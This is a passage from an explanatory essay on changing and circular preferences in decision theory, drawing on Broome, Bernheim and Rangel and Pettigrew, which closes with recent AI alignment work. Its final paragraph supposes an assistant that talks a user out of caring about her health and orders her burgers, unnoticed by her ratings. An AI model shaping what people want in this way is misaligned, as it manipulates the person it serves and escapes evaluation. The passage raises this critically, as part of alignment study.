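The ice cream case works because chocolate on Monday and chocolate on Friday count as different outcomes. But if any two outcomes may count as different, every pattern of choice becomes consistent. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) discusses an example from the philosopher John Broome. Maurice's preferences are circular, since he prefers staying home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying home. But Maurice can say that staying home when he could have gone mountaineering is a different outcome from staying home when he could have visited Rome, because it makes him look like a coward. There are then four outcomes instead of three, and his preferences are no longer circular.

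Broome's worry is that the same move would excuse anyone, so the requirement to have consistent preferences would be empty. It is the ethical counterpart of the objection that a hidden variable can fit any behavior. He suggests two possible restrictions:

- Two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other.
- Outcomes may differ in any way, but a person must be indifferent between them unless the difference justifies a preference.

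The distinction between eating a burger when hungry and eating one when full would pass either test, since hunger affects how good the burger is, but the distinction between ordering before and after eight o'clock would normally fail. Both restrictions rely on a judgment about what it is rational to care about, which an observer can't infer from Alice's orders.

The philosopher James Dreier would defer more to Maurice. He would ask whether Maurice really cares about the alternative he turned down, and check this against his preferences between imaginary pairs, such as mountaineering and staying home when Rome was on offer. Mamou replies that someone could fail this check and still have a good reason for circular preferences, because a different comparison might matter to them. He argues that decision theory assumes a description containing everything relevant to the agent, and that we need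 a separate theory of how to find one. Filipović's *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* also criticizes attempts to rescue the requirements of rationality by redescribing outcomes.

Economists face the same question when they use choices to judge policies. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, separate the options a person has from ancillary conditions, which may affect the choice but which a policymaker shouldn't treat as relevant to welfare. Examples include which option is the default and when the person chooses.

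Bernheim and Rangel suggest separating an option's features from the ancillary conditions by asking what would change if someone else made the decision. A red car stays red whoever picks it, so its color belongs to the option. Choosing at a particular time is something the chooser does, so it changes when someone else decides and belongs to the ancillary conditions. They treat hunger as relevant to welfare, so a full description of Alice's dinner would specify what she eats if she is hungry and what she eats if she isn't.

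Read and van Leeuwen's snack experiment shows why the distinction matters. People chose unhealthy snacks more often when the snacks were delivered than when choosing a week ahead, even when they were about equally hungry both times.

To rank options, Bernheim and Rangel say that $x$ is unambiguously chosen over $y$ if the person never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available. If in the morning Alice picks a salad for dinner, but at night she picks a burger, neither is unambiguously chosen over the other. If she would never skip dinner when she could have either, both rank above skipping it. Some people would discard the evening choice as a lapse of self-control, while others would discard the morning choice because they think she can appreciate a burger properly only when it is in front of her. Bernheim and Rangel hold that choices alone can't resolve this dispute, and their method leaves the comparison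 open unless someone gives an independent reason to discard one of the choices.

### Which self should decide

One such reason might be that Alice doesn't want to want fast food, as her request for refusals suggests. Pettigrew considers the proposal that people should follow their preferences about which preferences to have. He objects that these higher-order preferences can change too. At night, Alice might be glad to crave burgers and wish she had never worried about her health. He also argues that when someone's desires conflict with their wishes about those desires, they can restore consistency by changing either. Alice could decide that she was too strict with herself in the morning. Pettigrew sees no principled reason why the higher-order preference should always take priority.

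He proposes instead that a person should give weight to all their selves, past, present and future, and average their utilities. With the values from the meal example and a weight of $w$ on night Alice, the two dinners are worth

$$\text{salad: } 10(1-w) + 7w = 10 - 3w, \qquad \text{burger: } 4(1-w) + 10w = 4 + 6w$$

The salad is better unless night Alice's weight is above two thirds. Weighting the selves avoids giving all the authority to one of them, and it can treat the ice cream case as most people would. But someone has to set $w$, and neither Alice's choices nor the comparison of her utilities determines it. One could argue for a high weight because night Alice eats the dinner, or for a lower one because other selves will live with its effects on her health.

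### Changing preferences in recent AI alignment work

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) identifies two ways in which current methods for aligning AI systems with people's values assume that preferences don't change. Some methods target a fixed set of values. Others personalize, but target whatever the user currently seems to prefer. An assistant of the second kind would serve morning Alice in the morning and night Alice at night. The paper quotes a proposal by Kanwal and Tran (2026) to treat alignment as "regulating how AI systems influence the evolution of human preferences."

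*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines people whose moral preferences shift over time and argues that what an AI system should aim for depends on the cause of the shift. If later decisions reflect better-formed preferences, the system should follow them. If people have stopped considering all the information in front of them, it may do better to follow what they chose when they did consider it. If they are still working out what they think, it should keep asking. The cause therefore matters for deciding whom to help as well as for predicting behavior. For instance, an experiment showing that Alice's evening order was a habit would weaken the case for following it.

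*Constructive Alignment* (2026) warns that a snapshot of someone's preferences can misrepresent their longer-term commitments. It also argues that satisfying expressed preferences isn't enough to show that a system is aligned, because the system can shape what people come to want. For example, one assistant might help Alice eat healthily, as she asked, while another talks her out of caring about her health and orders her burgers. If she is equally satisfied in both cases, her ratings won't distinguish the two assistants.
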